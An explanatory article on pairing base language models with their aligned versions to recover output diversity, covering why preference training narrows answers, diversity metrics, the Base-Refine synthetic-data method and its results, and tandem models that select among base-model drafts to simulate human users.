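# Combining base and aligned language models at inference time to regain diversity

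## Why would anyone pair a base model with its aligned version?

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers usually build one in two stages. The first stage, pretraining, produces a *base model*, which has learned to continue text from very large collections of web pages, books and code. Developers then turn it into an *aligned model* by training it further, first on examples of instructions with good responses and then, usually, on people's preferences between responses. Companies tend to label aligned models "instruct" or "chat". In 2024, for example, Meta released Llama-3-8B, a base model with eight billion parameters, and its aligned version, Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

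A base model treats an instruction as text to continue, so after a question it may produce an answer, a second question, or the rest of a forum page. An aligned model, the only kind most people use, answers the question but tends to give much the same answer every time. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking for a summer trip destination in the United States. Over repeated runs, the base model names different places, while the aligned model often names the same one. The repetition becomes noticeable when someone wants twenty story ideas, or ten thousand varied examples for training another model, rather than a single answer.

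Researchers have therefore looked for ways to combine the base model's variety with the aligned model's competence by running both at inference time, when text is generated. Most direct tests of the idea use open models from 2024 with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

### From scores to words

A model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw score, the *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities:

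$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the *temperature*, which the user sets. The resulting probabilities form the *next-token distribution*. *Sampling* means drawing one token at random according to these probabilities. The software appends that token to the text, and the model starts again with the longer text.

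Suppose the text so far reads "This summer you should visit", and the only candidates for the next token are Maine, Utah and Ohio, with logits 3, 2 and 1. At temperature $T=1$, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. At $T=2$ they flatten to about 51, 31 and 19 percent, and at $T=0.5$ Maine's probability rises to 87 percent. Many experiments also use nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a set threshold, often 90 percent.

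With the prompt and settings fixed, two runs differ only because each token is drawn at random. If one token holds 99 percent of the probability at nearly every step, the two runs will produce the same text for long stretches.

### Why preference training narrows the answers

In the usual form of preference training, developers first train a *reward model* to predict how much people would like an answer. They then adjust the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Written for a single prompt, the goal is to choose a distribution $\pi$ over whole answers $y$ that maximises

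$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{base})$$

The first term is the average reward $r(y)$ of answers from $\pi$. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over all answers of $\pi(y)\log(\pi(y)/\text{base}(y))$. It is zero when $\pi$ equals the starting distribution and grows as the two move apart. The positive number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The best possible $\pi$ has a simple form:

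$$\text{aligned}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\text{base}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

$Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. We can check the result by substituting it into the goal, which then becomes $\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{aligned})$. A KL divergence is never negative, so the goal is highest exactly when $\pi$ equals the aligned distribution.

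Everything that matters for diversity sits in the exponential. If one answer earns $d$ more reward than another, training multiplies the odds between them by $\exp(d/\beta)$. Take three trip suggestions whose rewards lie within 0.3 of each other (the numbers are invented for illustration):

| Answer | Base probability | Reward | Aligned, β = 1 | Aligned, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Canyon | 30% | 7.5 | 35% | 81% |
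| Coast of Maine | 40% | 7.3 | 39% | 15% |
| New Orleans | 30% | 7.2 | 26% | 4% |

A strong penalty keeps the distribution almost unchanged. When β is 0.1, however, a reward gap of 0.3 multiplies the relative probability of two answers by about 20, and the Grand Canyon goes from less likely than Maine to more than five times as likely. Two independent runs of the base model would agree 34 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the aligned model. This can happen even if no rater dislikes New Orleans, because a slight average preference among raters, or just a quirk of the reward model, is enough to produce the reward gap.

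Under this formula, two answers with equal reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had before training, so the penalty alone does not flatten or sharpen the distribution. Real training only approaches the optimum that the formula describes. The starting distribution is also usually the instruction-tuned model, not the base model, so the formula leaves out the narrowing that happens during instruction tuning, which is large.

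### Scoring a group of answers

Each answer has its own quality, which researchers usually average over a group of answers to the same prompt. Diversity can only be measured across the group. A model that repeats one excellent answer ten times scores high on quality and as low as possible on diversity, so a paper that reports only one of these measures gives an incomplete comparison.

The simplest way to measure diversity is to count distinct n-grams, or runs of $n$ consecutive words. The answers "go to Maine" and "go to Utah" together contain four two-word runs, three of them distinct, so they score 0.75. This score measures *lexical* diversity, or variety of wording. It doesn't detect that "visit the Grand Canyon" and "the Grand Canyon is worth a trip" make the same suggestion, and it also changes with the length of the answers and the size of the vocabulary.

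Researchers measure *semantic* diversity, or variety of meaning, with a second model that turns each answer into a vector (an *embedding*), placing answers with similar meanings close together. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) takes 50 answers per prompt and averages the cosine similarity over all pairs, so a value near 1 means the answers are near-paraphrases. A related measure, the Vendi score, converts the pairwise similarities into an effective number of different answers, which equals one when all the answers are identical.

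Others sort the answers into clusters of equivalent meaning and count the clusters. The count is easy to interpret, but someone has to decide which answers are equivalent. In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, Ahmed and Elafifi (2026) asked a small aligned model "Should I buy a horse?" 64 times. The answers shared a framing but listed different considerations, and the clustering put nearly all of them in one cluster. A reader comparing the lists might have found more variety, and Ahmed and Elafifi treat their figures as an upper bound on how concentrated the content is.

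Quality scores come from a reward model, human raters, a general-purpose language model acting as judge, or, for tasks with a right answer, a check of whether the answer is correct. Automatic judges are better at ranking answers than at scoring them. When Ahmed and Elafifi scored 100 answers by hand, their ranking agreed fairly well with the judge's (a correlation of 0.79), but their scores were about 1.6 points lower on a ten-point scale.

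### How large the gap is

Wang and colleagues measured both diversity and quality in a pilot. They took open-ended prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and a chatbot, and sampled ten answers per prompt from each of the two Llama-3-8B models. They then counted the meaning clusters and scored every answer with a separate reward model.

| Model (2024) | Meaning clusters in 10 answers | Average reward |
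|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 8.13 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (aligned) | 2.58 | 7.62 |

The base model gives about eight different answers out of ten, and the aligned model gives between two and three. Wang and colleagues report that the base model has 3.15 times the diversity of the aligned model, which in turn has 5.95 times the quality of the base model. The quality ratio deserves little weight because the zero point of a reward scale is arbitrary, but on any reading the base model's answers are much worse. Some of its eight different answers are presumably ones that nobody would want.

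In newer pairs, too, the base model's output is more varied, at least in mathematics. Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Know Thy Reasoner*, sampled up to 32 solutions per problem from three model families released in 2025 and measured how far the solutions' embeddings spread around their centre. The spread was 0.35 for the base version of Qwen3 4B against 0.24 for its instruct version, 0.40 against 0.30 for OLMo-3 7B, and 0.56 against 0.32 for Nemotron-3 30B. The problems were hard and had a single correct answer, so these results are weak evidence of how much a 2025 model varies its travel advice or short stories.

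Choraria and colleagues could separate right solutions from wrong ones, which open-ended prompts do not allow. Much of the base models' variety came from the wrong solutions. For the Nemotron base model, the spread was 0.41 among correct solutions and 0.57 among incorrect ones, while the instruct models showed little difference between the two groups. Making many different mistakes counts as diversity on all of these measures.

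Some of the base model's variety is still useful. In sixteen attempts per problem, the OLMo-3 base model solved 85 percent of the problems at least once, while the instruct version solved 68 percent. The two Qwen3 versions were about level, at 90 and 91 percent.

### Where the probability goes

In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) examine the model's next-token distributions rather than counting clusters of finished answers. Their measure, the *branching factor*, is the exponential of the average entropy per token, where entropy is the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. A branching factor of 12 means that the model's choice of each token is, on average, as uncertain as the roll of a fair twelve-sided die.

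Across Llama-2 and Llama-3 models, alignment cut the branching factor two- to fivefold overall. At the start of an answer, it could fall tenfold, from about 12 to about 1.2. The difference compounds with each token, so if those values held for three tokens, the base model would have the equivalent of 1,728 equally likely openings and the aligned model fewer than two. Alignment also affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did.

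In both base and aligned models, the branching factor falls as an answer gets longer, because each new token narrows what can plausibly follow. Yang and colleagues separated this from the effect of alignment by replacing the beginning of the model's text with random tokens. The branching factor jumped and then fell again in both kinds of model. Alignment lowers the starting level and makes the early fall steeper.

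They also measured the effect of each training stage, using model families with published intermediate versions. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, instruction tuning reduced the branching factor by 42 percent and preference training by 21 percent. For the 13-billion version, the reductions were 15 and 26 percent. In a third set of models, instruction tuning reduced it from 4.05 to 2.35, and two methods of preference training each reduced it only slightly further, to 2.17. The exponential formula describes only preference training, so it accounts for just part of the narrowing, and for the smaller part in two of these three cases.

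Fortier and colleagues go further and doubt that alignment creates the sameness. They accept, citing West and Potts, that base models do better on tasks that call for unpredictable output. But when they followed the Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 families through training, the answers were already very similar after instruction tuning, with an average cosine similarity above 0.7 on most prompts, and later stages increased it only slightly. They did not include the base models in that comparison because base models need special prompts to give coherent answers. They tested them instead on writing metaphors, a task that a base model can complete.

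Given the opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the base version of Llama 3.1 8B compared time to many different things, including a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same line, 87 percent of the metaphors made time a river. The OLMo 3 and Qwen3 base models instead made time a thief in 85 and 76 percent of their metaphors, respectively.

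In a companion experiment, they fine-tuned the Llama model on about a thousand examples, one of which compared time to a sandwich. The model still compared time to a river. It adopted the sandwich comparison only when the training data repeated it five to seven times. This somewhat weakens Fortier and colleagues' claim that instruction tuning can amplify a favourite answer but cannot introduce one. However, these results cover only five metaphor topics, and real instruction tuning uses far more data.

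Yang and colleagues also found evidence for this. They let a 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 base model write, and had a small aligned model supply a single word wherever the base model's top choice had low probability. A few such words, mostly near the beginning, were enough to lower the branching factor. It seems likely that the base model already contains the assistant's narrow range of answers as one register among many, and that alignment makes the model use it all the time.

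The variety a base model brings to the combination depends on the text it is continuing. A cheerful assistant-style opening can remove much of that variety before the answer begins.

The label "base model" also needs some care with recent releases. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that nobody can rule out that newer base models, including Llama and Mistral, learned partly from other language models' output. Fortier and colleagues suspect something similar of Qwen3, whose base version needed less prompting than the others before its metaphors converged. If pretraining data contain more and more assistant-written text, base models may have less variety to contribute.

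### Why a higher temperature is not enough

Raising the aligned model's temperature can increase diversity without a base model, but it also makes incoherent answers much more likely. Applied to whole answers, a temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ before rescaling. At $T=5$, the factor of 20 between the Grand Canyon and New Orleans shrinks to about 1.8. But an incoherent answer that was a million times less likely than a sensible one is now only about 16 times less likely, and there are vastly more incoherent answers than sensible ones. Temperature weakens the small differences introduced by the reward model at the same rate as it weakens what the language model has learned about English. Real systems apply temperature token by token, and the same problem arises at every step.

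Ahmed and Elafifi tested the effect of raising the temperature on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. Going from 1.0 to 1.5 restored some diversity but lowered quality by 0.81 points on a ten-point scale. Choosing the most typical answer from the higher-temperature samples recovered at most 0.17 points, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. They tested no other sampling methods, some of which may do better.

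Yang and colleagues likewise expect adjusting the sampling settings to help little. They consider changes to training more promising, with collaboration between models as another option. Variety is not always desirable, since a user asking for a sum or a fact needs a distribution concentrated on the right answer.

### Four ways to combine the models

Simply pooling answers from both models does not help much. With five answers from each Llama-3-8B model, the average reward would be about 4.45, and half of the answers would still be base-model text of the usual quality. Combining the models more closely might let a single answer draw on both. Wang and colleagues find this plausible because earlier work found that a base model and its aligned version agree on most next tokens, so both can contribute to one text without constantly conflicting.

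Researchers have tried four main arrangements. In Base-Refine (BARE), the base model writes each draft and the aligned model rewrites it. In a tandem model, the base model writes several candidates and the aligned model picks one without editing it. Logit mixing combines the two models' scores or probabilities at every token before sampling. In turn-taking methods, such as Wang and colleagues' BACo, a *router* (a rule or a small model) decides which of the two models produces the next token or segment.

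## Does drafting with a base model and refining with an aligned one give better synthetic data?

Developers often train language models on *synthetic data*, meaning text that other language models have written. Sameness does more harm there than in ordinary use, because a training set contains thousands of answers, and a model probably learns little from one more version of an arithmetic problem it has already seen hundreds of times. Developers usually add variety by basing the prompts on a large stock of existing examples. OSS-Instruct, a method for generating programming exercises, draws on 80,000 snippets of code, and another method, Humpback, uses more than 500,000 pieces of text.

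In *BARE*, Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025) designed Base-Refine for people who have only a few examples, and their experiments use three. The base model supplies the variety that would otherwise come from a large set of examples, and the aligned model corrects the base model's errors. The researchers tested the method on Meta's 2024 Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. In some runs, they refined the drafts with GPT-4o, an aligned model that OpenAI released the same year.

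### One maths problem in two stages

Suppose someone wants a thousand school maths problems with worked answers and starts with three real ones. One of the three that Zhu and colleagues used is to find how many more children than adults belong to a church with 120 members, 40 percent of whom are adults.

The prompt for the base model describes the kind of problem in a few sentences and then lists the three examples, each between a start marker and an end marker. It ends with one more start marker, so the natural continuation is a fourth problem and the model doesn't need to follow any instruction. The software runs this prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0.7. Each draft is independent because the prompt never includes earlier drafts.

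In the second stage, the aligned model receives the drafts one at a time, along with the three examples. Its prompt contains instructions to match the examples' style more closely, clear up ambiguities and correct errors, without changing the problem's theme. It also runs at temperature 0.7. It rewrites every draft and discards none.

Zhu and colleagues show one problem both as drafted and as refined. The 70-billion-parameter base model's draft asked how many buses a school must rent to take 45 pupils on a trip if each bus holds 23. In its solution, the model divided 45 by 23, got 1, put the remaining 22 pupils in the school's van, and gave one bus as the final answer.

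The question was sound, but the answer was wrong and introduced a van that the question hadn't mentioned. The aligned version of the same model could have corrected only the answer, but it also rewrote the question to say that the school has no van or other vehicle. Its new answer explains that the 22 remaining pupils need a second bus. The result is wordier than the draft, but it is correct and still concerns a school trip. A tandem model can't edit, so it would have had to accept or reject the draft as it stood.

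The method works only if refining preserves the diversity of the drafts, and for maths problems it did. The average cosine similarity between pairs of problems was 0.313 for the base model's drafts and 0.305 after refining, compared with 0.421 for problems that the aligned model wrote on its own. If anything, the comparison favours the aligned model, because it ran at temperature 1.0, the highest at which its output stayed coherent.

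Refining did reduce variety somewhat on another task, writing spam and legitimate emails in the style of the Enron collection, a public archive of company email. Similarity rose from 0.350 in the drafts to 0.406 after refining. The aligned model alone scored 0.450, so refining erased more than half of the base model's advantage. With GPT-4o as the refiner, similarity rose only to 0.356.

### How real the items look

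Zhu and colleagues introduced the *indistinguishability rate* to measure the quality of single items. They show a strong language model, such as GPT-4o, one synthetic item among three real ones and ask it to find the synthetic one. The rate is the share of trials in which it fails. A judge that always finds the synthetic item gives a rate of 0 percent, while one that guesses at random gives a rate of 75 percent, because it is right one time in four.

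For maths problems, the rate was 44 percent for the base model, 51 percent for the aligned model, 54 percent for Base-Refine and 64 percent for Base-Refine with GPT-4o as refiner. Refining improved the drafts, but the judge still picked out the synthetic problem more often than it would have by guessing.

The rate exceeded 75 percent on some other tasks, reaching 90 percent for the aligned model on questions about Wikipedia passages and 93 percent for Base-Refine on posts to internet newsgroups. The judge was mistaking real items for the synthetic one more often than chance would explain. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the model writing the most typical kind of item, which looks more genuine than real data, where some items are always odd. A higher rate above 75 percent may therefore mean only that the synthetic items are blander.

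*EPSVec* (2026) reports a similar result for film reviews. Aligned models' reviews opened in far fewer ways than real IMDb reviews. A classifier trained on real reviews also labelled the aligned models' reviews as positive or negative much more accurately than it labelled real ones. Real reviews often mix praise and complaint, which the aligned models' reviews mostly didn't. The experiment supports drafting with a base model, although it did not test refining.

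Copying also inflates the indistinguishability rate. In a programming task, the 70-billion-parameter base model repeated phrases from the three real examples it was given and scored 57 percent, against 49 percent for the aligned model. Arithmetic errors lower the rate only if the judge notices them. Training a model on the data is a better test of its quality.

### Results on school maths

Zhu and colleagues *fine-tuned* (further trained) Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an aligned model with one billion parameters, on 1,000 synthetic problems. They then tested it on 500 problems from GSM8K, a standard collection of school maths word problems.

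Before fine-tuning, the small model solved 21.8 percent of the problems. Fine-tuning it on data from the 70-billion-parameter base model alone raised that only to 22.4 percent. With Base-Refine data, it solved 29.8 percent, or 35.8 percent when GPT-4o did the refining.

A thousand real problems from GSM8K's training set gave only 26.6 percent. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model can learn more from data designed for both quality and variety than from the original human data. Answer length may also matter. The refined bus answer spells out each step, whereas the real examples are terse, and a very small model may learn more from reasoning that skips nothing. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

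### How much of the gain comes from the base model

A second pass might improve the data whichever model wrote the first draft. Zhu and colleagues tested this by using the aligned 70-billion-parameter Llama model for the first stage and leaving the second stage unchanged. The table shows the small model's accuracy on GSM8K after fine-tuning on each set.

| Who wrote the drafts | No refining | Refined by aligned Llama 70B | Refined by GPT-4o |
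|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B base | 22.4% | 29.8% | 35.8% |
| Llama 70B aligned | 17.8% or 22.4% | 25.4% | 30.8% |

Base drafts beat aligned drafts by 4.4 points when Llama is the refiner and by 5.0 points when GPT-4o is. Switching the refiner from Llama to GPT-4o adds 6.0 points with base drafts and 5.4 with aligned drafts, so the choice of refiner matters slightly more than the choice of drafter. GPT-4o refining aligned drafts scores 30.8 percent, about the same as Base-Refine with Llama throughout (29.8 percent).

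The base model seems to help by adding variety. After refining, problems that began as aligned drafts looked more real to the judge than those that began as base drafts, with indistinguishability rates of 63 and 70 percent against 54 and 64 percent. The small model still learned less from the aligned-draft problems, which lacked variety, with an average similarity that stayed at about 0.42.

Chance could account for some of these differences. If a model's true accuracy is $p$ and the test has $n$ questions, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

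$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For an accuracy of 30 percent on 500 questions, the standard error is about 2 points. The difference between two such accuracies has a 95 percent margin of nearly ±6 points, so neither the 4.4-point nor the 5.0-point difference is conclusive on its own. But all the models answered the same questions, which usually narrows the margin, and both differences favor base drafts. Base drafts probably help here, though it is uncertain by how much. The standard error also leaves out random variation between training runs, and the paper gives only one accuracy for each data set.

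The table has two scores for the data that the aligned Llama model wrote alone because the paper reports both, even in its latest version (May 2025). The main results give 17.8 percent, and the first-stage experiment gives 22.4 percent. If 17.8 is correct, base drafts were already 4.6 points better before refining, about the same lead as afterwards, and the benefits of the two stages add up. If 22.4 is correct, base drafts have no advantage until another model refines them. The charts also show 17.8, and two other data sets also score 22.4, so the 22.4 here is plausibly a copying mistake.

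The paper's headline claim depends on the choice of baseline. Its abstract reports a 101 percent improvement on GSM8K over data from aligned models alone, and the abstract for a 2025 workshop presentation, *Leveraging Base Language Models for Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation*, repeats the figure. That figure is the relative increase from 17.8 to 35.8 percent. From a baseline of 22.4 percent, the increase would be 60 percent.

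Even with the lower baseline, the comparison is uneven because only one side used GPT-4o. Data written by GPT-4o alone led to a score of 22.4 percent, so a comparison with GPT-4o on both sides also gives a 60 percent improvement. With Llama models on both sides, the improvement is 67 or 33 percent, depending on which value of the disputed baseline is used.

The prompts also differ, since the one for aligned models working alone includes a request for "very concise reasoning" and the refining prompt does not. GPT-4o also wrote its own problems at temperature 1.2 but refined at 0.7. GPT-4o's own problems and the aligned Llama model's problems were about equally repetitive, but training on the first set barely improved the small model, while training on the second, after GPT-4o had edited it, brought the model to 30.8 percent. Differences like these in the setup might explain that gap. The gain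 of 4 to 5 points from changing only the drafter is therefore the fairest estimate of what the base model adds.

### Other tasks

Maths was one of six tasks. For two others, recognising spam in the Enron emails and assigning posts to one of 20 newsgroups, Zhu and colleagues generated 500 items and trained a small classifier. For maths and the remaining three, they fine-tuned a language model on 1,000 items. Those three were HotpotQA (short questions about Wikipedia passages), PubMedQA (yes-or-no questions about medical abstracts) and a LiveCodeBench task (predicting what a described program will output for a given input).

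The next table gives the results for the 70-billion-parameter pair. All figures are accuracies except those for Enron, which are F1 scores multiplied by 100. F1 balances missed spam against false alarms.

| Task | Test items | Base only | Aligned only | Base-Refine | Base-Refine, GPT-4o refiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 500 | 22.4 | 17.8 or 22.4 | 29.8 | 35.8 |
| Newsgroups | 500 | 29 | 30 | 49 | 47 |
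| PubMedQA | 100 | 73 | 73 | 79 | 63 |
| HotpotQA | 100 | 53 | 55 | 54 | 56 |
| LiveCodeBench | 442 | 24.4 | 26.0 | 25.6 | 27.4 |
| Enron | 500 | 81.9 | 84.8 | 77.1 | 84.6 |

The method wins by 19 points on newsgroup posts. On HotpotQA and LiveCodeBench, it matches the aligned model alone or does slightly worse. On Enron, it does worse than either model alone, and using GPT-4o as the refiner only brings it back level.

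A stronger refiner isn't always better, either. On PubMedQA, GPT-4o produced the worst data from the 70-billion-parameter base model's drafts, at 63 percent. Those drafts were poor, with an indistinguishability rate of 31 percent. GPT-4o raised the rate only to 40 percent, while the aligned Llama model raised it to 72. Zhu and colleagues comment that a model good at writing data may not be good at improving it. They also note that they used general prompts instead of tuning them to each refiner.

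The method did better with the 8-billion-parameter pair. Base-Refine led the aligned model by 7.5 points on LiveCodeBench (28.1 against 20.6), 9 on HotpotQA, 14 on the newsgroups and almost 12 on Enron, but only 1 on PubMedQA. Maths could not be compared because the small aligned model's output broke down. Refining added nothing on the newsgroups, however, where the unrefined base drafts scored 41 percent and Base-Refine scored 40.

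The HotpotQA and PubMedQA results, favorable or not, deserve little weight. With 100 questions and an accuracy near 55 percent, the standard error is 5 points, and the difference between two accuracies has a margin of error of about 14 points. The abstract's second headline figure, an 18.4 percent improvement over an established way of generating questions from documents, is a rise from 49 to 58 correct answers out of 100 on HotpotQA, which is within that margin.

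Zhu and colleagues also report two values for one of the PubMedQA results. For GPT-4o refining the small base model's drafts, accuracy is 79 percent in a chart but 72 percent in the full results. GPT-4o alone reached 71 percent, so if 72 is correct, using the drafts gave almost no advantage.

The LiveCodeBench result for the smaller pair is firmer, since a 7.5-point lead on 442 questions is hard to attribute to chance. The resulting model scored 28.1 percent. Zhu and colleagues call it comparable to the best models of similar size, but the two they name scored about 32.5 percent, one of them with the help of 80,000 code snippets.

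### Is variety really the reason?

Base-Refine rests on the idea that base drafts are more varied and that training on varied data works better. The maths results fit this idea, but the LiveCodeBench results don't. On LiveCodeBench, the base models were more repetitive than the aligned ones because they copied phrases from their examples. The smaller pair's Base-Refine items had an average similarity of 0.462, against 0.416 for the aligned model's items, and a lower indistinguishability rate, at 47 against 51 percent. Although the Base-Refine items were worse on both measures, the model trained on them did much better.

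Temperature tests on the same task gave a similar result. When Zhu and colleagues lowered the small aligned model's temperature from 1.0 to 0.5, the similarity among its items rose from 0.365 to 0.450, and the model trained on those items improved from 20.1 to 22.9 percent.

The opposite mismatch occurred in maths. Asking GPT-4o to write each problem in the role of a different invented person lowered similarity to 0.308, as low as the base model's. Yet training on the resulting data gave a score of 24 percent on GSM8K, barely higher than without the roles. According to Zhu and colleagues, the roles changed surface details, such as who is buying what, but left the mathematics much the same. Embeddings reflect both kinds of difference, but only differences in the mathematics are likely to help a model learn arithmetic.

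Drafting with a base model can improve training data, but average similarity poorly predicts when it will. Anyone choosing between the methods would have to train a model on a sample of data from each.

### When more examples or documents are available

The advantage of base drafts in maths shrinks quickly as more real examples become available. Zhu and colleagues varied the number of available examples from 3 to 3,000 and drew three at random for every prompt. They generated 1,000 items each time with the 70-billion-parameter models. Data from the aligned model alone scored 17.8 percent with 3 examples and matched Base-Refine at around 100. With 3,000 examples, both reached 33.4 percent.

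Base-Refine scored between 29.8 and 36.8 percent across the range, with no steady trend. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the base model's variety is at least as useful as variety from carefully collected examples. But someone who can write or find a hundred good examples may not need a base model. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether larger data sets would need proportionally more examples.

The ranking stayed the same when the smaller pair generated 10,000 items for LiveCodeBench instead of 1,000, with 23.3 percent for Base-Refine, 19.2 for the base model and 18.1 for the aligned model. All three scores were lower than with 1,000 items, though the larger runs went through the data only twice instead of four times.

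Source documents can also supply variety. For HotpotQA and PubMedQA, every group of ten questions came from different passages. On HotpotQA, similarity was nearly identical for the 70-billion-parameter base and aligned models, at 0.209 and 0.216. Zhu and colleagues consider these values too noisy to support conclusions, but the result makes sense because each new passage gives an aligned model something new to write about.

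### A test on telecommunications faults

Documents did not close the gap in *Think Less, Label Better* (Shi, Macdonald and colleagues, 2025), a study from the telecommunications company Ericsson that comes closest to an outside test of Base-Refine. The task was to generate questions and step-by-step answers about repairing mobile network equipment. Qwen3-14B-Base wrote the drafts and the aligned Qwen3-8B refined them, both newer models from 2025.

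They chose 41 topics about power failures and asked for ten question-and-answer pairs on each. For every topic, a search system fetched the three most relevant passages from troubleshooting manuals. The base model received these passages and three examples, drawn at random from 50 that experts had checked, and wrote a question and answer. The system then searched again with the new question, and the aligned model rewrote the answer using the results.

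Unlike Zhu and colleagues, they filtered the result, using Qwen3-8B to score every pair. They kept only pairs where the passages could answer the question, supported the response and contained the technical terms used, and where the response addressed the question.

| Power-failure questions | Base only | Aligned only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs generated | 386 | 394 | 813 |
| Pairs that passed the filter | 13 | 303 | 273 |
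| Usable share | 3.4% | 76.9% | 33.6% |
| Average similarity of questions | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Indistinguishability rate | 69% | 86% | 75% |

The base model alone produced only 13 usable pairs out of 386. Adding a refiner made the usable share ten times larger and kept a good part of the variety. But the aligned model alone produced more usable pairs from half as many attempts. At these rates, a thousand usable pairs would take about 3,000 drafts with both models and about 1,300 with the aligned model alone. The combination probably yielded less because the base model still wrote the questions, and rewriting an answer can't fix a question that the manuals don't cover.

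The combination's indistinguishability rate was 75 percent, exactly what guessing produces. The aligned model scored 86 percent, which Shi and colleagues take as a sign of higher quality, though the score may partly reflect how typical the model's questions were. They recommend the aligned model for the most usable data from the least computing, and the combination for large collections that need broad coverage.

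A second experiment reversed the order. It used TeleQuAD, a collection of questions based on the technical specifications for mobile networks, to generate ten items on each of 50 topics. This time 49.2 percent of the combination's output was usable, compared with 26.8 percent for the aligned model and 21.5 percent for the base model. The combination's questions were also as varied as the base model's. Their similarity was 0.36, compared with 0.60 for the aligned model's questions.

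Shi and colleagues don't explain the reversal. In the power-failure experiment, the combination's usable share also ranged from 25 to 49 percent depending on how they cut the manuals into passages. The yield of base drafts therefore seems to depend heavily on the documents and how the system presents them, so neither the 33.6 nor the 49.2 percent is much of a guide to what another company would get.

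The comparison also mixes the effect of alignment with that of size, because the base model had nearly twice as many parameters as the aligned one. The model that judged the pairs had written or rewritten most of the answers, so it may have favoured its own style over the base model's. Shi and colleagues report no results from a model trained on the data, so it is unknown whether a model would learn more from the more varied questions.

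### Use in published data pipelines

No independent replication of the school maths experiment seems to have appeared by October 2026. Two data pipelines published in 2026 take their variety from existing text rather than from a base model's drafts.

*Mimir* (2026) describes training a language model with fewer than two billion parameters on English and Danish material that its developers were free to use. To turn ordinary documents into instructions with responses, they had Gemma 4 31B write candidates and then, in a separate call, check each against a list of criteria. This method has two passes, as Base-Refine does, but the same model does both, and the documents determine what each candidate is about. The English documents alone yielded about three billion tokens of training text.

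*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares ways to rephrase existing text with a model for use in pretraining. The wording of the rephrasing prompt had the largest effect on the models trained on the result, and rephrasers with more than ten billion parameters were not always necessary. Variety in the output mattered more than consistent formatting. The team used a model with 1.7 billion parameters to generate a 486-billion-token collection, which outperformed earlier synthetic collections at as little as a thirtieth of the generation cost.

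## What happens when the aligned model only selects among base-model drafts?

An aligned model that rewrites a draft can correct mistakes, but it can also replace the draft's wording with its own. When Base-Refine wrote emails in the Enron style, rewriting erased more than half of the variety that the base model had added. To prevent this, the base model can write several complete drafts, and the aligned model can pick one and return it unchanged.

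In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) call this pairing a *tandem model*. They want language models to stand in for human users, for instance when a company tests a chatbot before real people try it. Aligned models do this badly because their training gives them the single voice of a helpful assistant. A base model learned from the writing of many people, and Kang and colleagues describe it as a mixture of speakers. Generating a reply is like sampling a speaker who fits the conversation so far, then sampling something that speaker might write.

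In one example, a person planning a day out had a private list of ten wishes, including outdoor seating because of COVID. The other party opened by asking how the person was. The real person and the base model both replied that they were fine. The aligned model returned the greeting and immediately asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Across the model families, aligned models averaged 2.8 to 6.6 wishes per message, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models.

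Base models sometimes draft replies that don't belong in the conversation, and over a long exchange their drafts can drift from what the person wanted. The aligned model is meant to filter out such drafts.

### How a tandem model works

The base model receives the conversation as plain text with no instructions. The text ends with the label of whoever speaks next, such as "User:", so the natural continuation is that person's reply. The software samples N continuations and cuts each off where another speaker's turn would begin. The aligned model then reads the conversation and a numbered list of these continuations.

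Kang and colleagues describe two ways of choosing. In the first, the aligned model writes a plan of what the person believes, wants and intends to do next, then scores the candidates and copies out the best. In the second, it checks the candidates in order against a list of criteria and returns the first that meets them all. The second prompt forbids rejecting every candidate, so the model returns a reply even when all the candidates are poor. The paper does not give separate results for the second version or state the size of N.

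Both versions forbid rewriting, and the second prompt requires the model to copy the candidate character for character. Kang and colleagues reason that an aligned model is good at judging which reply fits a conversation, even though its own replies sound like an assistant's. If it could edit, its style would return. In a thread about a video game, for example, the tandem model's reply was mostly lower-case, had hardly any punctuation, and spoke of loving "spamming buttons". An aligned model that could edit would probably have corrected the capitalization and punctuation.

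### Results in five kinds of conversation

Kang and colleagues tested the idea on Reddit threads, two collections of people's chats with language models (WildChat and LMSYS-Chat), and two collections of task-focused conversations (MultiWOZ, which contains enquiries about restaurants and sights in Cambridge, and DialOp, which contains travel planning). They chose 1,024 points in each of the first three collections, 807 in MultiWOZ and 306 in DialOp. At each point, every system wrote eight replies in place of the human's.

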